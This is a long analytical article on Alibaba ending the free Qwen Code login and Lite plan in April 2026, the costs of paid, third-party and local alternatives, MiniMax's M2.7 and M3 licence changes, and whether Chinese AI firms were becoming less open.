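Renewals and upgrades for the Lite plan ended at 18:00 Beijing time on 13 April, the day Alibaba cut the free allowance to 100. Alibaba Cloud gives that date on its Chinese site and attributes the closure to a "product upgrade". The international site had also dropped Lite by May. At that point, *AI coding subscriptions* from Qwen Cloud, a brand under which Alibaba sells access to its models, listed a single plan at $50.

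Someone who first learned of the shutdown on 15 April had missed the $10 Lite plan by 26 days. A half-price coupon for a new customer's first month had expired on 31 March. People already on Lite could use it until their subscription ran out, but then had to pay five times as much for Pro or find something else.

Alibaba was withdrawing its cheapest subscription, the $10 plan, at the same time as its free service. That plan would have been the easiest to sell to people who had been paying nothing, so its withdrawal makes it less likely that Alibaba closed the free login mainly to turn users into subscribers. Alibaba may still have hoped that some would pay $50, but the shortage of computing capacity seems a better explanation for both withdrawals.

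### What the old allowance would have cost

An allowance of 1,000 free requests a day comes to 30,000 over 30 days, a third of Pro's monthly limit of 90,000. Pro costs $50 a month, or about $0.00056 per request at the full limit, so the free allowance would have cost $16.67 a month at that rate.

Users could not buy part of a Pro subscription. Lite had the same price per request as Pro ($10 ÷ 18,000), so its closure raised the minimum payment without changing the price per request.

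| Requests a day | Requests in 30 days | Cost at Pro's rate | Cheapest plan while Lite was on sale | Cheapest plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | $1.67 | $10 | $50 |
| 600 | 18,000 | $10.00 | $10 | $50 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | $16.67 | $50 | $50 |
| 3,000 | 90,000 | $50.00 | $50 | $50 |

The prices are those on the international site. Lite would not have replaced the whole free allowance, since someone making 1,000 requests a day would have used up its quota in 18 days. But it would have been enough for many ordinary users. Both of Ludditus' sessions, for example, were well below the 600 requests a day that Lite allowed on average.

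Light users could pay Alibaba Cloud by the token instead. By the earlier estimate for Qwen3.6-Plus, 100 requests a day would cost about $20 a month, or about $6 with caching. Pro becomes cheaper at around 250 requests a day without caching and around 840 with it. A pay-as-you-go key was therefore probably the cheapest official option for an occasional user in April, provided the user monitored their spending.

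In a billing guide from April, Qwen Cloud advised newcomers to start with pay-as-you-go and its free tokens, and recommended the Coding Plan for daily users of coding agents. If a coding agent uses 20,000 input tokens per request, a quota of a million tokens covers about 50 requests, half the free tier's daily limit even after the April cut. New customers have 90 days to use the quota, under a rule that Alibaba Cloud (2025) introduced in September 2025.

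### OpenRouter, Fireworks AI and other API keys

OpenRouter passes each request to a company that hosts the chosen model and charges by the token, though some models have free versions. Inventive HQ gives the settings for connecting Qwen Code to a free version of Qwen3-Coder through OpenRouter, and warns that prompts sent to the shared free tier may become training data. This is a risk for private code, because a coding agent's prompts contain large parts of the files it reads.

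This free model is separate from Qwen OAuth. The user needs an OpenRouter key, and OpenRouter and its hosts decide how long the model stays free.

Fireworks AI also charges by the token, but it runs the models itself, whereas OpenRouter can send requests for the same model to different hosts. Fireworks users deal with one company but can use only the models it hosts.

Qwen Code also accepts API keys from model makers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These give access to stronger models than the free login did, but the models may not work as smoothly in a program that Qwen adapted for its own models. Long conversations also cost more with the more expensive ones.

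API keys also need more care than the old browser sign-in. Anyone who has a key can run up charges on the owner's account, and Qwen Code stores keys in plain text if the user puts them in its settings file. Qwen recommends keeping them in a separate environment file outside version control, which programmers use to track and share code.

### Running a model at home

A local model has no daily limit and no charge per request, but it must fit in the computer's memory. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, is a realistic choice for a coding agent. The full version takes up 55.6 GB (about 16 bits per parameter), and a compressed version takes up 16.8 GB (about 5 bits per parameter).

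The compressed version fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and leaves about 7 GB for the conversation and other working data. A computer with 32 GB of memory shared between its processor and graphics chip can also run it. An ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory cannot load even the compressed version. The full version needs an 80 GB data-centre card or several consumer cards.

A home user could not expect to fit anything close to the free login's million-token context into those 7 GB. Software such as Ollama can move part of a model into the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly. Compression also makes the model somewhat less accurate, and a 27-billion-parameter model is already less capable than Alibaba's larger ones.

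People who already own the hardware pay only for electricity. Buying a graphics card just to replace the free login is harder to justify. If a suitable card cost $1,000 (an assumed price), the same money would buy 20 months of Pro.

Brethof AI's *Qwen Code review* lists seven steps for setting up a local model through the program's setup screens, including entering the local address, a placeholder key and the model names, though a single command also works. A local model keeps prompts and code off other companies' servers. But Qwen Code collects usage statistics by default, so a user who wants no data to leave the machine has to turn that off too.

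### The Token Plan

By May, Alibaba had a second subscription for Qwen Code users, the Token Plan, which it sold first to teams. Subscribers get monthly credits, and each request uses credits according to the model and the number of tokens. A long conversation therefore costs more than a short one, which was not true of the free login or the Coding Plan.

In June, the international plan cost $30 per team member per month for 25,000 credits, $100 for 100,000, or $200 for 250,000. Qwen Cloud's *AI token subscriptions* gives an example of a Qwen3.6-Plus request that uses about 3.18 credits. The request has about 49,000 input tokens, 83% of them from the cache, and 573 output tokens.

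At that rate, the $30 plan covers about 7,900 requests a month, or 262 a day. Matching the old allowance of 1,000 a day would take 95,400 credits a month, which requires the $100 plan, at twice the price of the Coding Plan. Across the three plan sizes, each request costs about 4.5 to 7 times as much as on Pro.

The example also shows how generous the Coding Plan was. The request would cost about 0.0318 yuan at Qwen3.6-Plus's mainland list price, so one credit is worth a hundredth of a yuan and the $30 plan buys about $36 worth of inference. A Coding Plan subscriber who used all 90,000 requests on conversations of this length would get about $417 worth for $50.

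Alibaba had good reason to prefer selling credits, and its current terms also favour the newer subscription, the Token Plan. In late November, the newest Qwen model in the Coding Plan was Qwen3.7-Plus, while Token Plan subscribers in China could use Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max. Alibaba Cloud also limited the number of Coding Plan subscriptions it sold on the Chinese site, releasing new places every day at 09:30 Beijing time. Brethof AI says the $50 plan is rationed in the same way.

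Individuals could buy the Token Plan outside China by July, when Qwen Cloud's *Token Plan* (2026) listed three sizes for them. The Chinese version for individuals had four sizes in late November, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Overview*:

| Plan | Yuan a month | Approximate dollars | Credits a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 39 | 5.70 | 20,000 |
| Essential | 79 | 11.50 | 45,000 |
| Standard | 139 | 20.20 | 80,000 |
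| Pro | 312 | 45.40 | 200,000 |

Alibaba had raised the credits in all four on 9 November and lowered the price of the largest. If a request still used 3.18 credits, the smallest would cover about 210 requests a day. This is a rough estimate, because the plan doesn't include Qwen3.6-Plus and other models use credits at different rates. Still, a cheap official subscription was again available in China, for little more than half the price of the old $10 plan.

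Alibaba Cloud uses these individual subscribers' prompts and output to improve its models, but it promised the international teams that it would not train on their conversations. Both versions prohibit automated scripts, as the Coding Plan does.

Pay-as-you-go customers also got a newer model. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that Alibaba made Qwen4-Max generally available through Qwen Cloud on 16 November.

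### Free offers after April

Alibaba gave away more hosted inference later in 2026, but mostly through Qoder, a separate coding platform with its own terminal agent.

| Period in 2026 | Provider | Free offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 22 June | Qoder | 200 Qwen3.7-Max requests a day |
| Late August to 1 September | Qoder | 500 credits a day for Qwen models, for five days |
| 18 to 30 September | Qoder | Qwen3.8-Flash without using credits |
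| From 18 September | Qoder | 100 credits a day, with no end date announced |
| October | GMI Cloud, a hosting company | A temporary trial |

The June offer was 200 requests a day to Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba Cloud lists at 12 yuan per million input tokens and 36 yuan per million output tokens. Under the earlier assumptions about request size, those requests would be worth 51.60 yuan ($7.51) a day, slightly more than 1,000 requests to Qwen3.6-Plus.

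Alibaba ran this offer differently from the free login. Qoder's *Qwen3.7-Max* (2026) gave the closing date in advance and said that one instruction could use four requests. Alibaba also limited the offer to the first account on each device, which would have stopped people from collecting several allowances as they had with Qwen OAuth.

The day after the free tier ended, Alibaba announced discounts of up to 80% on Qoder between 22:00 and 08:00 Beijing time. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours*, interprets the hours as an attempt to win American customers. Alibaba may also have wanted to use computers that would otherwise sit idle overnight. It later gave Token Plan subscribers in China discounts during the same hours, which trying to attract Americans would not explain.

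The August credits, described in 智东西's *阿里全新Qoder上线！终于让编程能力外溢了* (2026), accompanied a relaunch of Qoder for people who do not write code. The daily reward that began in September is closer to a lasting free tier. According to IT之家's *Qoder福利* (2026), free users can claim it too, each day's credits last 30 days, and they work in Qoder's terminal agent. But users have to claim the credits every day, and Qoder has said only that the reward has no end date for now.

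Qwen Code still had no permanent free tier in early December 2026. Qwen's README from 5 November has new users set up a provider and an API key, with local models as another option. The setup command for Qwen Code in Alibaba Cloud's *Token Plan overview*, as of 2 December, requires a key from a paid subscription.

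## MiniMax's licence change and the comparison with Qwen Code

MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, released the weights of its coding model M2.7 just before Alibaba cut Qwen Code's free allowance. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) dates the release to 11 April, which may have been 12 April in China. Anyone could download the weights, but commercial use required MiniMax's written permission.

On 15 April, the news site Decrypt argued that this licence and the end of free access through Qwen Code both showed Chinese AI companies retreating from openness. The two events are less alike than that suggests, because MiniMax restricted what people could legally do with a model on their own computers, while Alibaba stopped paying to run models for other people. Alibaba did not change the licences for Qwen Code or for the model weights it had published.

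### What the M2.7 licence allows

The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell a piece of software as long as they keep the copyright notice. MiniMax started from that wording but granted the rights only "for non-commercial purposes". In a discussion on Hugging Face, one user asked whether writing a commercial application with the model would require permission, and another then pasted in MiniMax's text.

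The answer depends on how MiniMax defines commercial use. The definition covers any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", and MiniMax gives three examples:

- selling a product or service that relies on the model
- using an API for the model to support a commercial product or a company's operations
- deploying a fine-tuned (further trained) or otherwise modified version for a commercial purpose

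These are only examples, so a use can be commercial without matching any of them. A programmer who runs M2.7 at home to write an app for sale is using the model to make money, even though they are not selling access to it. Read literally, the first version of the licence required that programmer to get permission.

Commercial users also have to display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" prominently on a related website, user interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. Personal users only have to keep the copyright and permission notices in any copies they pass on, although one commenter mistakenly thought they had to display the name too.

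In *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, a republished summary of a blog post, Old Zhang's AI Learning reports that Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said running one's own copy of the model for coding was "absolutely allowed and free". MiniMax then added a clause headed "Permitted Free Uses". The revised licence expressly allows personal use, including coding and developing applications on one's own hardware (MiniMax, 2026). Non-profit organisations, academic institutions and researchers may use the model for non-commercial research or education. All these users may also modify it for the same purposes.

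The clause settles some cases but not the programmer's. The table gives a plain reading of both versions.

| Use of the downloaded model | Licence as first posted | Revised licence |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist writes a program for personal use | Free | Expressly free |
| A university does non-commercial research | Free | Expressly free |
| A programmer at home writes an app to sell | Probably needs permission | Unclear |
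| A company's staff write software to sell | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| A cloud company charges for access to the model | Needs permission | Needs permission |

The programmer's case is still unclear because MiniMax permits the "development of applications" as a personal use but kept the old definition of commercial use. Lee's statement favours the programmer, but as one commenter pointed out, a company would have to consider whether Lee had the authority to interpret the licence before relying on it.

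Some users also worried about how the licence affects code that the model writes. One argued that if a volunteer used M2.7 to fix a Linux graphics driver, every company that later used Linux would be breaking the licence. That seems exaggerated, because the licence covers use of the model and works derived from it, with no separate rule about its output, and the volunteer would not be using the model mainly to make money. But a company whose programmers used M2.7 at work would have a problem, because their use would be commercial.

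### When MiniMax changed the terms

Decrypt reported that MiniMax changed the terms after releasing the model. For the ban on commercial use, that is probably wrong.

In the Hugging Face discussion, a user linked to a version of the repository from about six hours before the public release and called its licence "so much more reasonable". A commenter in *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, also found a milder licence in the commit history, which records changes to the files, and thought MiniMax had replaced it moments before the release. Both put the change before the release. They were angry with MiniMax and would surely have complained if it had imposed the ban after people had downloaded the model.

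A surviving file, LICENSE-CODE, supports part of their account. It was at one point in M2.7's GitHub repository, and in it MiniMax (2025) used the MIT licence with the extra condition that commercial products display the name "MiniMax M2.7". The file's name suggests that it covered only the code published with the model. A separate file, LICENSE-MODEL, would have covered the weights, but one of the commenters says it never took effect.

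MiniMax had also used the file name LICENSE-MODEL for the licence of its previous model, M2.5, so that licence is the best guide to what the M2.7 file contained. MiniMax (2026) granted a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, distribute and modify M2.5, and did not ban commercial use. It prohibited nine kinds of use, the second of which was any military purpose. The commenter who discussed the unused M2.7 file objected to the second prohibited use in that file because it conflicted with the GPL, a widely used free-software licence, so the two files were probably very similar.

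MiniMax changed the terms in users' favour after the release by adding the clause on free uses. The text first posted on Hugging Face goes straight from the definition of commercial use to the disclaimer of warranty, so the clause is missing from the middle and the user had not simply cut off the end. Old Zhang's AI Learning also says MiniMax added the clause after the public argument.

Lee also dropped MiniMax's original description of the licence, "modified MIT", after complaints. NVIDIA's page still uses the label "Modified MIT License" and describes the model as ready for commercial use, while AMD's copy of MiniMax's model description lists the licence only as "other".

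The order matters legally as well as for MiniMax's reputation. If the company had released M2.7 under the milder terms and then banned commercial use, people who had already downloaded it could have argued that they kept their original rights. Because MiniMax changed the licence before the release, hardly anyone could make that argument.

Decrypt's account would have fitted an earlier model, M2, better. MiniMax put M2 on Hugging Face on 27 October 2025, and NVIDIA (2025) listed it under the MIT licence. *Update LICENSE*, a change by rogeryoungh, later replaced the label "mit" with "modified-mit". In *YES!!*, the user CyborgPaloma, who had celebrated the original licence, complained that MiniMax had switched "after the fact without saying anything". CyborgPaloma objected less to the new condition than to the loss of an open-source licence.

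MiniMax had therefore been adding licence conditions for months, but the change with M2.7 was much larger than the earlier ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, also contrasts M2.5's modified MIT licence with M2.7's non-commercial one.

| Model | Launched | Commercial use of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | 27 October 2025 | Allowed under the MIT licence, which MiniMax later modified |
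| M2.5 | 13 February 2026 | Allowed, apart from nine prohibited uses |
| M2.7 | 11 April 2026 | Only with written permission |
| M3 | 1 June 2026 | Allowed after a notice to MiniMax, with permission needed above a revenue threshold |

### Ryan Lee's defence

Lee first defended the licence on X, on 13 April according to the timestamp encoded in the post's address, and then wrote a longer reply on Hugging Face. The main reason Lee gave was that other companies were running MiniMax's models badly. Some compressed them too much, some used the wrong prompt format, and some secretly substituted a different model. Users who tried these services concluded that MiniMax's models were mediocre, while hosting companies that ran them properly went unnoticed.

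A company hosting an open-weight model can save money by storing each parameter in fewer bits. This can lower the quality of the answers, and customers who see only the answers can't easily tell. A host would need MiniMax's permission before charging for access to M2.7, so MiniMax could insist on a minimum quality. Ollama obtained a commercial licence before it offered the model as a cloud service, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning.

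But the ban also covers uses that don't cause that problem. A company that runs M2.7 on its own servers for its own programmers needs permission too, even though it can't damage MiniMax's reputation with outside customers. Lee also described the licence as a balance between open-source values and "business sustainability", which suggests that quality was not the only concern. If every commercial user has to contact MiniMax, it can charge the ones it thinks will pay.

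Lee said that some people at MiniMax had not wanted to release the weights at all, and described the restricted release as "the best outcome I could get". Lee admitted that the licence was imperfect and that "modified MIT" had been "a poor choice of framing". Lee wrote that personal use was free with "no strings attached", and that businesses should get in touch but would not necessarily have to pay.

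MiniMax's licence prohibits five uses, including military use and deliberately harmful misinformation, and these prohibitions apply to everyone. Commenters quickly noticed that the phrase "no strings attached" was therefore inaccurate.

Lee also warned that a backlash would make it harder to argue for the next open release, because colleagues who had opposed this one would point to the thread. Several users thanked Lee and the team in reply for releasing the weights. Others saw the disagreement inside MiniMax as a reason to want clearer terms, since one employee's assurances might not last.

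### Trademark law and the "open source" label

The most practical suggestion from critics was to use trademark law. One commenter proposed that MiniMax let anyone run the model but allow hosts to use the MiniMax name only if they met its standards for precision, context length and speed. A host that compressed the model heavily would have to sell it under another name, and businesses using the weights privately would need no permission.

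This would have matched the problem Lee described more closely than a ban on commercial use. MiniMax had already reserved its trademarks in the M2.5 licence, except in the notices the licence required. But the company would have had to find bad hosts and pursue them one by one, possibly in several countries. Trademark law also often allows a seller to state truthfully whose product it is using, so a host might have been able to keep naming the model. The requirement to display "Built with MiniMax M2.7" would have worked against the idea, since it makes commercial users advertise the name MiniMax wanted to protect.

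The same commenter suggested the Affero GPL, a free-software licence that requires companies offering a modified program over a network to share its source code. This would have kept commercial use legal, but it would not have stopped anyone from running the model badly. Many companies also avoid the licence because of its sharing requirement.

Other critics objected less to the terms than to how MiniMax described them. "If you are closed, say it," one wrote. That user liked the model and had the hardware to run it, but was considering alternatives because earning even a small amount might break the licence. In a separate Hugging Face discussion, a user accused MiniMax of lying by calling M2.7 open source, and cited the Open Source Initiative's definition. Others replied that MiniMax had given away a model that cost millions to make and people were complaining about the packaging.

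The critics were right that M2.7 is not open source, because an open-source licence permits commercial use and the M2.7 licence does not. Anyone can still download, inspect and run the model, so it is open-weight, and calling it "closed" would also be misleading. The M2.5 licence already fell short of the usual definition of open source because it prohibited certain uses, but most companies were unaffected until the M2.7 licence banned commercial use.

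### The milder licence for M3

MiniMax retreated from the ban with its next flagship model, M3. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3* dates the launch to 1 June 2026, less than two months after M2.7. In a post shared by the company's account, Lee thanked users for their comments on M2.7 and repeated their complaint that requiring prior approval for any commercial use "was too much". PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model* reproduces the beginning of the post.

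The M3 licence, published on Hugging Face, requires most commercial users to send MiniMax one email. Those whose products or services using the model bring in more than $20 million a year need written permission. Commercial users must also display "Built with MiniMax M3". MiniMax kept the definition of commercial use and the five prohibited uses from the M2.7 licence.

The licence applies the threshold to the revenue of the products and services concerned, whereas PulseAugur's AI-generated summary applies it to the company's annual revenue. On a plain reading of the licence, a company with sales of $500 million that put M3 in a product earning $2 million would only have to send the notice.

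In a discussion on Hugging Face, several users welcomed the change and thanked the team for listening, although one pointed out that the definition of commercial use was as ambiguous as before. This matters less under the M3 licence, because a small business that is unsure whether its use is commercial can send the email and display the name. In the older discussion about M2.7, a user asked Lee to apply the M3 licence to that model too, so that they could use it professionally.

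MiniMax's terms for another model were stricter. According to a user's complaint, they excluded developers in the EU, the US, the UK and South Korea unless they obtained a separate licence. Lee replied that anyone who applied would get access automatically, but the form asked for a company's full legal name, which a hobbyist might not have.

### Testing the comparison with Qwen Code

Suppose a small start-up in early April 2026 uses Qwen Code with the free login and runs MiniMax's M2.5 on rented servers. On 15 April its programmers lose their free requests. They can keep using Qwen Code by connecting it to a paid service the same day, and they can download Alibaba's open weights and use them commercially. They can also keep running M2.5 under their existing licence, but to replace it with M2.7 they have to write to MiniMax and wait for permission.

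A student with an ordinary laptop would take the opposite view, having lost a free coding agent that was probably better than anything the laptop could run. The M2.7 licence lets the student use the model for free, but this is little help because its 230 billion parameters take up about 230 GB even at eight bits each.

Alibaba therefore took something away mainly from individuals, and MiniMax restricted businesses while trying to keep individuals on its side. The other differences are just as large:

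| | Alibaba and Qwen Code | MiniMax and M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Free hosted inference ended | Commercial use of new weights required permission |
| Licence terms | Unchanged | Much stricter than for M2.5 |
| Cost of continuing as before | Computing for every request | Little direct cost, but possibly lost sales |
| Effect on existing users | They lost access within days | They could keep using older models |
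| What happened next | No permanent free tier returned to Qwen Code | M3 had a milder licence |

The most important difference for Decrypt's argument is the cost of continuing. A company can believe in open weights and still decline to pay to run a model for strangers. Alibaba's offer of 1,000 free requests a day granted no open-source rights, so ending the offer did not take any away. However, Qwen itself had encouraged people to confuse free requests with open source in January, when it promoted the requests as part of its open-source strategy.

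Decrypt had evidence from Alibaba that was more relevant to its wider claim than the end of Qwen Code's free tier. Qwen3.6-Plus was a closed model, and withholding weights bears directly on openness. Decrypt also cited a Financial Times report about Alibaba's strategy. Old Zhang's AI Learning bases its own version of the trend on three models, and compares M2.7 with Qwen3.6-Plus instead of with the free tier. The third model is Kimi K2.5, whose maker requires commercial users to display its name if they reach 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, which affects few companies.

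Later events in 2026 do not fit a steady retreat either. MiniMax relaxed its terms with M3, and Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August. Both companies were still willing to publish large models, but they did not treat every model alike.

Alibaba and MiniMax did share a commercial problem, since both sell hosted inference and both had been giving away something that customers could use instead. Programmers with 1,000 free requests a day had little reason to buy Alibaba's Coding Plan, and companies could get M2.7 from a cheaper host than MiniMax. In April both companies made the free alternative less attractive or unavailable.

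Old Zhang's AI Learning partly attributes the pressure on MiniMax to cloud companies, including Alibaba Cloud, that sold other developers' open models through cheap coding subscriptions. Alibaba Cloud had added MiniMax models to its Coding Plan by the end of March. If this explanation is right, Alibaba's sale of MiniMax models was part of the reason for MiniMax's restriction. Lee did not name any hosts, so it is unclear whether MiniMax had Alibaba in mind.

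Both companies also handled their changes badly. Alibaba gave users at most two days' warning, and MiniMax put a misleading label on its licence. A MiniMax employee did at least answer the complaints in public and give reasons for the change, while Qwen's notices included no reasons.

### What Decrypt's usage figure measures

To show how much influence Chinese developers had gained through openness, Decrypt also reported that their open models had grown from 1.2% to about 30% of usage. The numbers match those in *State of AI* (2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that covered about 100 trillion tokens.

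The study measured weekly shares of the tokens passing through OpenRouter. The 1.2% figure came from a low week in late 2024. Chinese open models reached nearly 30% only in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13% over the year studied. The increase was real, but comparing the lowest week with the highest makes it look larger and more settled than it was.

Token counts also give heavy users more weight. One coding agent that processes ten million tokens counts as much as 1,000 people who use 10,000 tokens each. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who choose between many companies' models, so they are not typical AI users. The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy access straight from a model's maker, and anyone who runs downloaded weights at home.

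The figure also excludes requests made through Qwen Code's free login, which went directly to Alibaba, and the use of MiniMax's models on private servers, which the M2.7 licence affected most. The study was finished months before April 2026. Its figures are good evidence that Chinese open models had become popular with developers on OpenRouter, but they cannot show whether Chinese companies were becoming less open.

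## Alibaba's move towards paid and closed models

Decrypt took its account of Alibaba's strategy from another newspaper, almost certainly the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*. If that report is right, Alibaba's managers wanted the AI division to make more money, which would be an obvious motive for ending a free service. But the report doesn't mention Qwen Code. A timestamp in the audio version's web address suggests that the newspaper published the report by 11 April, two days before Alibaba cut the free allowance.

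### The Financial Times report and its sources

The Financial Times reported that disagreements over strategy had led senior members of the Qwen team to leave, and that Zhou Jingren, previously chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, had then taken charge of Alibaba's AI division. Those who left included Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a strong supporter of open models, and Hui Binyuan, who specialised in coding.

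Senior managers had reportedly pressed Lin about how much Alibaba was spending to train models that it then gave away. The pressure grew when three Chinese rivals, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot, released models around the Lunar New Year that were better than Qwen's at coding. In March, chief executive Eddie Wu announced the Alibaba Token Hub, a business unit that put the model-training team and the consumer and business applications under one management so that Alibaba could make money from its models faster. Wu also headed a new committee on AI strategy.

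The newspaper's sources for these and related claims were not equally strong:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Zhou took over after disagreements led senior people to leave | Two unnamed people and a staff memo |
| Some people inside Alibaba worried that open models had no clear way of making money | Several unnamed people |
| Lin's team cared too much about benchmarks and open source | One unnamed person |
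| Selling the use of models would become a key driver of the cloud business | Eddie Wu, on an earnings call |
| A company that only builds models will be in a difficult position | Brian Wong, a former Alibaba executive |
| Alibaba wants to become "the 'Google of China'" | Duncan Clark, a consultant |

All the information about the managers' motives therefore comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources, and Alibaba declined to comment. Wu's public statement was about which business Alibaba expected to grow, not about open models. Wong and Clark gave opinions on the market and did not claim to know what managers had said to Lin.

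### Other explanations for the departures

Lin may have left for reasons that had little to do with open source. Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, cites an unnamed insider who blamed the departure on Alibaba's habit of having teams compete on the same project. Lin's rival was Steven Hoi, a former professor who worked on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Both reported to Zhou.

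CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reports that Alibaba also planned to split the Qwen team into several independent units, which left Lin with far fewer people to manage. Executives admitted at an internal meeting that they had not explained the plan well. These accounts can all be true, since a manager under pressure over costs could also lose staff and face an internal rival. But they make it harder to treat Lin's resignation as proof that Alibaba had turned against open models.

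Lu reports that Hui headed Qwen Code and had already joined Meta in January, so the March reorganisation cannot have caused that departure. Hui had been gone for at least ten weeks when Alibaba closed the free login. A new manager might have cared less about keeping the free tier, but there is no public evidence of what Hui or any successor thought about it.

### How Alibaba makes money from AI

Alibaba Cloud sells access to its models by the token and also rents out chips. Customers who rent chips pay for the rental time, whichever model they run.

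Chip rental brought in most of Alibaba's AI-related cloud revenue in April, according to the Financial Times. Token sales were a small part of cloud revenue and had low margins because of strong competition. They were growing, however. In May, Wu expected annual recurring revenue from models and applications to pass 10 billion yuan, or about $1.4 billion, in the June quarter, as Alibaba Cloud reported. (Annual recurring revenue is what a business would earn in a year if its current level of repeat sales continued.)

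Giving away weights can help the rental business. At a conference in Dubai in February, chairman Joe Tsai said that Alibaba made money from open Qwen models because people trained, developed and ran their own models on its infrastructure. Alibaba Group's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) contrasts this with companies that develop models but have no cloud to sell. A source close to Alibaba Cloud similarly told Lu that models would become ordinary infrastructure, that the money would be in computing power, and that open models would make Alibaba better known around the world.

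But the customer can take the same weights to another company. The table shows what Alibaba earns from a model under an ordinary open-source licence and from a closed model.

| What the customer does | Open weights | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Buys tokens from Alibaba Cloud | Token charges | Token charges |
| Rents Alibaba Cloud's chips to run the model | Chip rent | Not possible |
| Buys tokens from another host | Nothing | Not possible without Alibaba's agreement |
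| Runs the model on its own computers | Nothing | Not possible |

Closing a model removes the two cases in which Alibaba earns nothing. Those customers may not start paying Alibaba, though, because they can choose a rival's open model instead. Alibaba also loses the rental income from customers who would have run the open model on its chips. According to CnTechPost, the company was still trying in March to work out how much open models affected its API sales.

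There was some reason to doubt that Alibaba's open strategy was working. According to figures Lu cites from the research firm IDC, Alibaba Cloud had 27% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, while ByteDance's Volcano Engine had 49.2%. In the third week of February 2026, no Qwen model was among the most used on OpenRouter. Neither fact is conclusive, since Alibaba's share might have been even smaller without open models.

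The free login fitted badly into this business because its users paid neither rent nor token charges. It could pay for itself only if enough of them later became paying customers.

### Which models were open and which were closed

Qwen3.6-Plus, which Alibaba launched on 2 April and offered through the free login, was one of several closed models released at about that time. The newsletter AI Central also lists new image and multimodal models as closed. Alibaba had already started closing its video models. It published the weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, but offered versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only as commercial services. More than 100 developers supported a GitHub request for the version 2.5 weights, but Alibaba did not release them.

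Yet on 16 April, the day after the free login closed, Qwen published the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in an announcement titled "Agentic Coding Power, Now Open to All". Qwen3.6-27B followed on 22 April. People who had lost free hosted access could download these models if they had a computer that could run them.

In February and early March, Qwen published the weights of eight Qwen3.5 models, according to its own list. The largest had 397 billion parameters and was the downloadable counterpart of Qwen3.5-Plus. For Qwen3.6 it published the weights of two models, and the larger had 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many. Qwen3.6-Plus had no downloadable counterpart, so Alibaba was now keeping its largest models closed and releasing weights only up to its middle range.

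Alibaba was already keeping its very largest models closed before April 2026. 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* traces the practice to 2024, when Alibaba offered Qwen-Max-0428 only through its chat service and API. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* dates the start of the closed Max line to January 2025, while *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes top Qwen models as closed since late 2025. The 2024 date is the most convincing because it comes with a named model. Alibaba therefore kept its best models closed for the whole time the free login existed, including the months when it gave away 2,000 requests a day.

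These were the main Qwen language models of 2026:

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open |
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open |
| By late April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| By June | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Open, custom licence |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
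| By 26 August | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open, but possibly not open source |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open, Apache 2.0 |

The website Claw Times reports that the weights of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview are closed. In *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, Constantin (2026) questions whether the licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next meets the conditions for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act.

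### Wu's pledge and the August download figures

Wu approved Lin's resignation on 5 March and told staff in an internal email that day that Alibaba would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy". The email alone is weak evidence of its plans, because Alibaba had an interest in reassuring employees and outside developers that day. But Alibaba continued to release weights. Even the person who criticised Lin's team to the Financial Times expected Alibaba to keep publishing advanced open models "in some areas".

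The pledge was also vague. Wu did not promise to publish the largest models or every model in a series, so Alibaba could keep its word with a few small models a year. His email did not cover free hosted inference. Qwen's January promise of "an open-source and free strategy" had covered it, but Alibaba kept only the open-source part.

In August, Alibaba announced that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares this with 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, both from a Hugging Face report.

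The comparison is unfair. Google's and Meta's numbers are Hugging Face's own counts for 2026. Alibaba supplied its own figure, which combines downloads from Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese repository, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). Rai also attributes all 3 billion downloads to the previous six months, which is doubtful. Alibaba Group was already reporting more than a billion in February, so 3 billion is more likely the total since the first Qwen release.

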